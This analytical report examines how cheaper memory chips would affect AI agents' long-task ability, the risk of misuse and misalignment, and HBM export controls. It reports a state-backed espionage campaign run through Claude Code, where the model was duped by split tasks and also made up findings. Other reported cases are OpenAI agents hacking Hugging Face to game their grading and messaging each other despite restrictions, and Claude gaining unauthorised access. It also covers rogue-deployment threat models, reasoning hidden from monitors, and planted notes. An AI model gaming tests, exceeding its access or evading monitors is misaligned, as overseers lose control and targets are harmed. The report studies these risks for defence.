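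The value of a larger budget depends on why the agent fails. Random mistakes take little extra work to fix if the agent can detect them. Suppose Ord's constant failure rate holds and an agent with a 12-hour horizon attempts a 12-hour task. If it works straight through, it succeeds half the time. If it can check its work after each hour and redo a failed hour once, each hour succeeds 99.7% of the time and the whole task succeeds 96% of the time. This takes about 6% more work, plus the work of checking.

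Retrying helps little when an agent lacks a skill the task needs. GPT-5 always failed a third of its two-hour tasks and had mixed results on another third. Unlimited attempts, with a perfect way to recognise a correct answer, would let it solve most of the tasks with mixed results but few of those it always failed. Its overall success would rise from about a half to about two-thirds and then level off.

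*RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster, given different amounts of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick early progress but gained less from extra time, probably because the experts learned more from what they had already tried.

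Those agents are two years old, and Opus 4.6 now passes several of METR's tasks from the same collection every time or almost every time. Newer agents can also make good use of far larger budgets, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes problem, where a computer could check the final proof. Most long tasks have no such check, so an agent that works longer may only produce more work for somebody else to verify.

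### Where more memory would help and where it could hurt

More memory would help most directly when an agent has lost information it once had and still needs. A longer context window would keep failed attempts that nobody wrote down and rules that a summary omitted. Agents would also use fewer actions to look things up again.

Cheaper memory would also make budget failures somewhat less common. A server would lose fewer KV caches and could hold more sessions, so the same money would pay for more steps, checks and second attempts. This would help most on tasks where mistakes are random and easy to detect. Over time, cheaper memory could also make it affordable to train models on longer tasks, which could teach them some of the skills they lack, but this wouldn't help agents already in use.

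Extra memory would do little to prevent most of the other failures. An agent that can't do a certain kind of debugging would still fail at it, and agents would still make careless errors on 15-minute tasks and misread delivery dates in Vending-Bench. Since GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, failures that memory can't fix probably make up a large share of the total for agents of that generation.

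Some failures could become more common if scaffolds let histories grow to fill the larger window. The agent would have more outdated versions of each file to confuse with the current one, and a longer record of its own behaviour to imitate. A long history also harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5's work, because the model tended to stop early as its context filled.

A scaffold doesn't have to use all the available memory, though. It can compact the history early, keep the full text in a file and start a new session when the agent strays from its task. In Salle and colleagues' tests, early compaction didn't measurably lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The user's rules would still have to be stored outside the summary.

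## Would cheaper memory make autonomous agents more dangerous?

An agent that runs out of memory, money or time stops doing any harm it was doing, so cheaper memory would help dangerous runs continue as well as useful ones. It would also help agents remember the rules their users give them. Whether the overall danger rises depends on the kind of harm. In an accident, an agent does damage nobody intended. In misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful. A misaligned agent pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user wants.

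Cheaper memory would probably increase the risk of misuse most, because long attacks would cost less and people could run more of them at once. It should make accidents from forgotten instructions rarer. Its effect on the risk from misaligned agents depends largely on whether agents keep recording their work in text that people can read.

### Attacks with many steps

Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps, each depending on what the attacker found earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to check whether agents can do this. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an agent needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

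Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that soon afterwards a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

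AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A safety test with a small token budget can therefore understate what the same model will do once tokens are cheaper.

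Longer tasks also need bigger budgets. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to

t^a, with a between 0.7 and 1

where t is the time the task takes a person. A task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

These budgets depend on memory more than they seem to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for new input to those models and about a tenth of that for cached input. It therefore seems that AISI counts the agent's history again at every step and that the servers read most of it from a stored KV cache. Without the cache, the same attempt would cost about $500. Cheaper memory could lower the price further.

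But $85 is already a trivial sum for a criminal group or a government. If an attack fails because the model lacks a skill, halving the price of each attempt won't make it succeed. Cheap tokens are a poor substitute for a strong model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns, and that performance eventually levels off in every generation of models. It also estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when the model runs.

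The strongest models, though, haven't levelled off within AISI's token budgets. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI also suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and hacking often gives clear feedback, since a password either works or doesn't.

The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no defenders and don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. On a real network, a longer attack also gives the victim more time to notice it.

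### An espionage campaign that ran on notes

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) confirms a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main stages, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

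The campaign continued across sessions over several days, although most Claude models then had context windows of 200,000 tokens. The attackers' scaffold tracked each attack, and Claude recorded its findings in text files, which let the work resume after interruptions and pass from one operator to another. This external memory was enough, so a shortage of HBM can't have held the attackers back. A more obvious obstacle was that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check everything.

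Short contexts may even have helped the attackers. They divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. A model with the whole operation in its context would have been more likely to recognise an attack.

The attackers controlled the scaffold, so they could have kept splitting the work no matter how large Claude's context window was. But Anthropic could see all the sessions. Cheaper memory would lower a provider's cost of having a monitoring model read a customer's sessions together, which could reveal a pattern that no single session shows.

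### When limited ability is the main safeguard

Longer runs matter more if agents' limited capabilities are the main thing preventing harm. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

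METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If METR is right, anything that makes models more capable on long tasks reduces the margin of safety. Cheaper memory could do this, though better training could do it faster.

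METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission, but not to make one highly robust. Starting one might take a few steps, but keeping it running while people look for it could take weeks of careful work. The agent would have to remember where its copies are and which of its actions might have attracted attention. It could keep that information in a notes file, but an investigator could find the file and use it as evidence.

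### Ten times as many sessions

The clearest effect of cheaper memory is that more agents could run on the same hardware. An eight-chip B200 server running Llama 3.1 405B has 726 gigabytes left for the cache that stores session histories, enough for 11 sessions of 119,000 tokens at 61 gigabytes each. If a better design made each session's cache ten times smaller, or 6.1 gigabytes, the server could hold 118.

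An operator could also make room for 118 sessions by adding memory. The table compares the two approaches when every agent is writing, assuming the extra memory doesn't increase the chips' total read speed.

| | Sessions | Data read per token | Time per token | Total output per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original server | 11 | about 1,490 GB | 23 ms | about 470 tokens |
| Cache ten times smaller | 118 | about 1,530 GB | 24 ms | about 4,900 tokens |
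| Ten times as much room | 118 | about 8,060 GB | 126 ms | about 940 tokens |

Adding memory can make room for ten times as many agents, but limited bandwidth slows each one to less than a fifth of its original speed, so together they produce only about twice as much text. If each agent's cache were smaller instead, the chips would read about the same amount of data as before, and bandwidth would allow the full tenfold increase in text.

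The eight chips would not have enough computing power to write 4,900 tokens per second. For each token, Llama does about 810 billion calculations with its weights and about 980 billion more to compare that token with 119,000 earlier ones. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an agent also took in about four new tokens for each one it wrote. At that ratio, writing 4,900 tokens per second would take about 45,000 trillion calculations per second, but Nvidia rates the eight chips at about 18,000 trillion at this precision.

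If the chips sustained half their rated speed, they could keep about 24 agents busy. If each agent also spent half its time waiting for tools, the chips could serve about 47. The real gain in this example is therefore between two and four times. Newer models could bring the gain closer to ten times, because many use only part of their weights for each token and some need far fewer comparisons.

In Hong and colleagues' tests on a real chip, extra cache space also brought smaller gains as the total grew.

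More sessions would let an attacker pursue more targets at once, or make more attempts at the same one. A model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the target never reacts. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the others.

Large numbers of agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test gained access to the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to send one another messages despite restrictions on doing so.

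Kapoor and Narayanan see these incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions, and that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had enough memory to run hundreds of agents. Cheaper memory would make more difference to people with small budgets, who can't afford hundreds of long sessions today.

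Cheaper memory would also help with supervision. A monitoring model needs its own KV cache to read an agent's history, so a design that lets operators run more agents also lets them run more monitors. Whether monitoring keeps pace depends on how much of the saving operators devote to it.

### Fewer forgotten instructions

An agent with a larger context window needs to summarize its context less often, so it has fewer chances to lose a rule. OpenClaw lost one this way before it started deleting email. The benefit is greatest when the whole run fits in the window, because the agent then doesn't need to summarize at all. In Salle and colleagues' tests, nearly half of the rules missing after ten summaries had been lost in the first. An agent that summarizes twice instead of fifteen times keeps more of its rules, but it may still lose an important one.

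Memory is also an expensive way to preserve a rule, since a scaffold can restate the rule after each compaction. A longer context has the advantage of preserving everything the user said, including passing remarks that no program would recognise as rules. But the agent may still drift from an instruction in its context.

Some accidents are not caused by forgetting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Remembering those instructions perfectly would not have corrected the mistake, because the instructions themselves were wrong.

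People may also respond to better memory by supervising less. If accidents per hour halve but users leave their agents alone for twice as long, each run causes as many accidents as before.

Remembering instructions does little to prevent harm from misuse or misalignment. An agent with a good memory follows a criminal's instructions more reliably, and a misaligned agent breaks rules even when it remembers them.

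### Records that people can read

Supervisors can read an agent's commands, notes and summaries, but not its KV cache or the fixed-size states that some newer models use. Researchers can extract some information from a model's internal numbers, but nobody can search them for the moment an agent decided to ignore a rule.

Anthropic's investigation of the four incidents shows how useful text can be. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a filter for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

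Sabotage by an AI agent is much easier to detect when the agent's written reasoning is available along with a record of its actions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, includes two tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to detect sabotage by other agents. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage from the agents' actions alone. When it could also read their reasoning, it caught 99%.

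A model has to write down long chains of thought because information can't otherwise return to its lower layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, and later tokens can use those results through the KV cache, but only in higher layers. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of unwritten thoughts can be. To continue past that limit, the model has to write a token, which it then feeds back in at the bottom layer. Fixed-size states also carry information from one token to the next, but they don't send it back down to lower layers.

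### How long a model can think without writing

The September analysis mainly aimed to estimate how much GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT). The model had to answer immediately on 37 sets of problems, including mathematics, puzzles and code. The analysis puts its 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 had managed about 3 minutes.

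The estimate is rough because many of the problems were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the sets, and a curve fitted to the short-answer problems gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers added 10 imaginary sets of problems, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. Adding only three imaginary sets, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, would have given 43 minutes. A commenter objected to assuming the results of tests that nobody had run, and the researchers agreed that they needed longer problems.

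A task that takes a person 40 hours is 60 to 160 times as long as this estimate. An agent doing such a task would have to write down intermediate results many times, and it would also leave a record of its commands. Its unwritten reasoning is unreliable even over much shorter tasks, since the horizon at an 80% success rate is only one or two minutes. Longer work should therefore leave more text to inspect, provided someone keeps and reads it.

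However, the text may not reveal everything. One commenter on the analysis argued that four minutes is long enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that an agent could do this again at every step. Another commenter thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too short to plan a way past good monitors, but doubted that companies were competent enough to build them. Both views are guesses, because the tests measured answers to problems and not secret planning.

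Text can also help a model think even when it contains nothing useful to a reader. When the researchers added up to 500 counting numbers to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The model apparently used the extra tokens for computation, but a monitor would have seen only the numbers.

This matters for safety assessments because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

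### How cheaper memory could make text less necessary

Unwritten reasoning is getting longer as models improve, regardless of memory prices. Developers could also build models that feed their internal results back to the lower layers without turning them into words. This design would remove the present limit on unwritten reasoning, and it doesn't depend on having more HBM.

Memory matters more when agents hand work to each other. A million tokens of English text take up about 4 or 5 megabytes. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro's compact KV cache for the same text is about a thousand times larger. Agents currently leave notes for later sessions partly because notes take little storage and bandwidth.

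If storing and moving caches became cheap enough, a developer could have one agent pass its cache directly to another copy of the same model instead of writing a note. The second agent would start faster and keep details that a note would leave out. A person would have no note to read, although the text the cache was computed from would still exist if the developer saved it. A learned state that an agent updated over months would be harder to supervise, since there might be no text that reproduced it.

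A longer context window wouldn't have this effect by itself. The agent might write fewer summaries, but a log of its full history is a better record than a summary and takes very little space to store. Reviewing the log is more work, though, because someone has to check a million tokens instead of five thousand.

### Notes that outsiders can change

An agent that reads email or web pages may copy something false or malicious into its notes file. That text can then affect the agent every time it loads the file, perhaps weeks later and in a different task, whereas without lasting memory the effect would end with the session. OpenClaw now keeps its standing rules in a memory file, so a planted rule would persist along with the real ones.

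Summaries can make the problem worse. If an agent reads on a web page that the user has approved a payment, the full history shows that the claim came from the page. After compaction, the claim may look like something the user said. A longer context would keep the source visible, but the planted text would also stay in the context for longer.

None of this depends on HBM, because notes can be stored on an ordinary disk. Better software can reduce the risk by recording who wrote each line, keeping the user's rules apart from the agent's own notes, and asking for approval before a rule changes. A user can also delete a false note, which isn't possible with a learned memory state. It is unclear how often people tamper with agents' notes in practice, so the risk is a reason for careful design more than a measured danger.

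### Copies outside large data centres

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer then can't monitor or withdraw that copy or ban its user, and users can often remove the safeguards added in training. If memory were cheaper, more machines could run a capable model.

Shrinking the cache further would now do little to lower the memory cost of running a large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up so much more space than its cache that another tenfold cut in cache size would save only 4.5 of the about 805 gigabytes needed for a single million-token session. A lower price per gigabyte would help much more because it would make the weights cheaper to hold in memory. With a small model on a home computer, the cache can still be the main problem.

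AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger Kimi K3 did not close the gap, since UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the best models at attacking the same range. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

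A 100-million-token attempt cost $85 with the Claude models, but about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, also an open model. DeepSeek's small cache is probably one reason for its low price, because most of the tokens in such an attempt are old history. This is the most direct sign that memory-saving designs make long attacks cheaper, but DeepSeek also made the least progress.

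People don't need hardware at home to misuse agents, because they can rent servers by the hour. But a rental company could still investigate a complaint or close an account, which it couldn't do for a machine in somebody's house. Cheaper memory would affect misuse mainly by removing that last point of control.

A misaligned agent trying to copy itself would need a suitable machine and a way to keep control of it. If it were a closed model, it would first have to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of the company without anyone noticing. Cheaper memory would make suitable machines more common but would not make the weights easier to steal.

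### Which dangers depend on HBM

The table gives a rough judgement of how cheaper memory would affect each kind of danger. "Little" means that other factors matter much more.

| Change | Accidents | Misuse | Misaligned agents | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer operations | Slightly more, if people supervise less | More, mainly for attackers with small budgets | More, if limited ability is the main safeguard | Partly HBM, through the price of cached tokens |
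| More agents at once | More | More | More | HBM, bandwidth and computing power |
| Fewer forgotten instructions | Fewer | Little | Little | Partly HBM, but software is cheaper |
| Less readable memory | Harder to investigate | Harder to detect | Much harder to detect | Model design, and cheap storage for caches |
| Tampering with notes | More | More | Little | Software |
| More places to run models | Little | More | Somewhat more | The price of memory of any kind, mainly for weights |

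Only the number of agents depends directly on HBM, and computing power soon limits that too. Memory affects long operations mostly by changing their price. The espionage group kept an attack going for days with text files, and an attempt at a 20-hour range costs less than $100, so well-funded attackers already have what they need. Cheaper memory would mainly let people with less money carry out long attacks, and let those who already do so attack more targets.

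For accidents, the benefits and risks of cheaper memory are more evenly balanced. It would let agents keep more of their rules in context, but it would also lead to more and longer runs, and so more chances for accidents. Developers can already get most of the safety benefit without more memory by storing rules separately and requiring approval for risky actions.

Misaligned agents are the hardest case to judge because there is little evidence of what they would do with more memory. For now, an agent on a week-long task has to write down most of its thinking, which makes it easier to monitor. Developers could preserve this advantage as memory gets cheaper by keeping full logs, giving monitors access to the reasoning, and having agents pass work to each other as text even when handing over a cache would be faster.

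## Could the supply of memory chips be used to slow agents down?

The number of agents that can run at once depends partly on HBM, so a government could in principle slow agents down by limiting how much HBM companies can buy. The memory shortage throughout 2026 and existing US restrictions on HBM sales to China give some idea of how this would work.

### A market sold out for years

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's advanced memory chips. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and that SK hynix has requests for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. SK hynix says its memory is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes deals still under negotiation. Its signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *AI Ate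 the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

HBM uses DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones, laptops and servers. When manufacturers switch capacity to HBM, they make less DRAM for everyone else. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. SK hynix (2026) made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won that quarter on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%.

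Much of the harm from scarce memory falls on other industries. According to *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026), shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, and in June an industry coalition warned the US government that cars, medical devices and telecoms could also become more expensive.

Agents increase demand for ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, because their tools run on ordinary servers. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary DRAM grew faster.

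### Why factories can't quickly make more

A stack of HBM has 8 or 12 DRAM chips on top of a base chip. The vertical connections that carry power and data through the stack take up area that could otherwise store data. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) compares two SK hynix products. The ordinary chip stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and the HBM chip stores 0.16, so HBM needs about 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data.

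Defects add to the cost of HBM. If each bond between chips works 99% of the time and one bad bond ruins the stack, about 92% of 8-chip stacks and 89% of 12-chip stacks work. Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose even more chips before stacking begins. Overall, a gigabyte of HBM needs about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to a Micron executive cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026).

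SK hynix is expanding as fast as it can. According to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, it planned to have M15X, a plant in Cheongju that makes HBM, at full capacity by the end of 2026. It is also building its first plant in Yongin and another, M17, in Cheongju. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, puts the company's investment at a minimum of 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025.

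New investment takes years to produce more chips. Samsung expects its 2027 investment to add little to its output in 2028. The research firm TrendForce expects supply to recover around 2028, Deloitte expects 2029 or 2030, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK hynix benefits if customers believe its forecast, because it encourages them to sign long contracts. Investors seem less convinced, as the company's shares have lost about half their value since the middle of the year despite record profits. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns that manufacturers could end up with too much capacity.

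### US controls on memory and rented chips

The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024. As Patel and colleagues described them in August 2025, the rules ban sales of separate HBM stacks to China but allow sales of processors with HBM attached if the processors' computing speed is below a set limit. Some buyers got HBM into China despite the ban by importing such processors and removing the memory.

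China is also developing its own supply. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT, its leading DRAM maker, had stockpiled manufacturing tools. They expected CXMT to match Micron's capacity for making HBM's vertical connections by the end of 2025, but CXMT's capacity would be for HBM2, a much older generation. Huawei's partners were producing HBM only on a research scale.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new rule, in force since 19 November, largely closes this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits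 on chip shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The new requirement doesn't cover HBM sold separately, which has its own entry on the control list, but advanced AI chips come with HBM attached.

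The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 36,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 333 of these chips, or 42 eight-chip servers.

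In the AgentX tests, one such server ran 196 agent sessions at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, a data centre could run roughly 8,000 sessions for Chinese customers without needing a licence under this part of the rule. Its computing power would be far too little to train a leading model but enough for a great deal of agent work, so the rule restricts developing new models much more than using existing agents.

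### What happened to Chinese developers

The HBM controls did not stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap with American ones. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the gap as narrowing in July 2026, more than 18 months after the controls tightened. AISI's cyber tests showed the same trend for open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, but Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation).

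Both options are now harder to use. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the launch could slip to early 2027 or later. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

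These are expectations, and they don't isolate the effect of hardware. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both the chip rule and OpenAI's and Anthropic's new measures against distillation. GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left, so the rule can't explain the whole delay. The reports also concern access to complete chips, which provide computing power as well as memory.

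### The case for limiting memory

Deliberately slowing agents down would require stricter controls than these, such as a cap on total HBM production or a licence for every large purchase.

Memory chips have advantages as a means of slowing agents down. A regulator would need to watch only three main suppliers, and long-term contracts make the large buyers easy to identify. Samsung has signed such contracts with 10 customers and SK hynix with 14. Inspectors can count HBM stacks, and a company that wanted to evade the limit would need years to build its own factory.

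Cutting the memory on each server would also limit agents especially severely, since the B200 server in the AgentX tests had a third less HBM than the B300 server but could hold only about half as many sessions.

High memory prices also raise the cost of running a powerful model privately. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs roughly 805 gigabytes for its weights and a single long session. That much ordinary DRAM would cost about $1,600 at an older price of 25 cents per gigabit, but about $13,000 at the October 2026 price of $2. It would also run the model slowly. This added cost is the only way that scarce memory clearly makes misuse harder, although $13,000 wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

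### Why the brake would slip

The 2026 shortage has not visibly slowed the leading agents. In METR's November update, the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, and in September OpenAI could run about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. Memory makers protected AI companies from the shortage by shifting production away from phones and PCs, so this is only weak evidence about whether restricting HBM itself would slow agents. But it shows that scarce memory can do a lot of damage elsewhere before it affects the most capable agents.

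Efficiency also improves much faster than production grows. According to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK hynix expects DRAM demand, as constrained by supply, to grow by about 25% in 2027. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about ten years, whereas DeepSeek cut the size of its cache tenfold between V3.2 and V4. The price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, is heading towards $4 per gigabit. At that price, enough memory for a million tokens of history costs about $16,500 with Llama 3.1 405B but $160 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of HBM would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel out that difference.

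Such savings don't shrink the weights, so a limit on HBM would still restrict how many copies of large models companies can run. It would do less to restrict how many agents share each copy.

Operators could also keep idle caches in cheaper storage. Ordinary DRAM is less attractive than it used to be, because it comes from the same manufacturers and now costs about half as much per gigabit as HBM4. Flash may be better. TechRadar reports that the benchmark price of flash held steady in October after 21 months of increases, and high-bandwidth flash could eventually replace HBM for some uses.

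A limit on memory would also affect both harmless and harmful uses. If it raised prices, the first users to stop would be those with the least money or the least to gain from an agent. Doubling the cost of a hacking attempt from $85 to $170 would hardly matter to a criminal, but a similar increase might lead a student or a small charity to give up using agents. Monitoring models also use memory, so operators might cut back on supervision to save money.

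An overall cap on the supply of memory chips would affect the richest developers last. Rojas notes that large cloud companies secure their supply years ahead, while small device makers are the most exposed to price rises. These cloud companies supply the developers of the most capable models, so a cap could give those developers a larger share of the world's agents.

Restricting the supply of memory chips would also need South Korea's cooperation, which could be expensive for the country. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by as much as $100 billion if large American technology companies cut their spending on infrastructure. If Samsung and SK hynix sold less, CXMT would have a stronger incentive to fill the gap.

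Another problem is that blocking new factories today would have little effect on output before 2028, and the HBM already in data centres would keep working. To slow agents within months, a government would have to ration current production.

### Does a shortage speed up efficiency research?

A limit on memory could partly defeat itself by giving developers a stronger reason to find ways to use less. Patel and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers respond to each increase in HBM by building larger models with longer contexts and dropping methods that save memory, then return to those methods when the added memory runs out. This is plausible, but it is an observation by industry analysts, who don't measure how much a shortage speeds up research on such methods.

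The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published designs for models with much smaller caches while US controls limited their access to chips, which seems to support the idea. But DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, before the HBM controls tightened and the current price rises began, though the earlier chip controls, from October 2022, may have encouraged it. Smaller caches also lower costs when memory is plentiful, and Nvidia, which has no trouble getting its own chips, is developing 4-bit caches. The designs of the leading American models are secret, so they can't be fairly compared with the Chinese ones.

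There is more direct evidence that hardware buyers adapt. According to 董's account of SK hynix's October earnings call, some customers are switching from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of 8 so they can build more AI processors from a limited supply. The same chips then make 1.5 times as many stacks, each holding a third less memory.

The AgentX results suggest that three B200 servers have room for about 66 million cached tokens, compared with about 86 million for two B300 servers with the same total HBM. The B200 servers have less room because each server needs its own copy of the weights, but they give the operator more processors. Customers who choose them apparently value the extra computing power more than the lost cache space, which suggests that cache space isn't their tightest limit.

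A shortage therefore probably does speed up work on efficiency, though nobody has shown by how much. The efficiency gains would also outlast the shortage, so if a government restricted memory for five years and then lifted the limit, developers would have both the more efficient designs and the additional memory.

### Limits on the agents themselves

A provider can also restrict agents directly by limiting how long they run, how much they spend or what they are allowed to do. It can introduce these limits within days and relax them for customers it trusts.

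| Limit | What it restricts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory supply | The total number of agents | Efficient models need less memory |
| Run length | Long unattended runs | An agent can restart from notes |
| Spending | The total amount of work, however many agents share it | A customer can open several accounts |
| Permissions | Particular actions, such as deleting files | Software can't recognise every harmful action |

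A limit on run length is the easiest of these to get around. The group that used Claude Code for espionage already worked across several sessions and resumed from text files. Run length is also a poor measure of a project's size when thousands of agents work in parallel. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and more agents might have finished sooner. A limit would still force a pause in which a person could check the work, as long as the agent couldn't restart itself.

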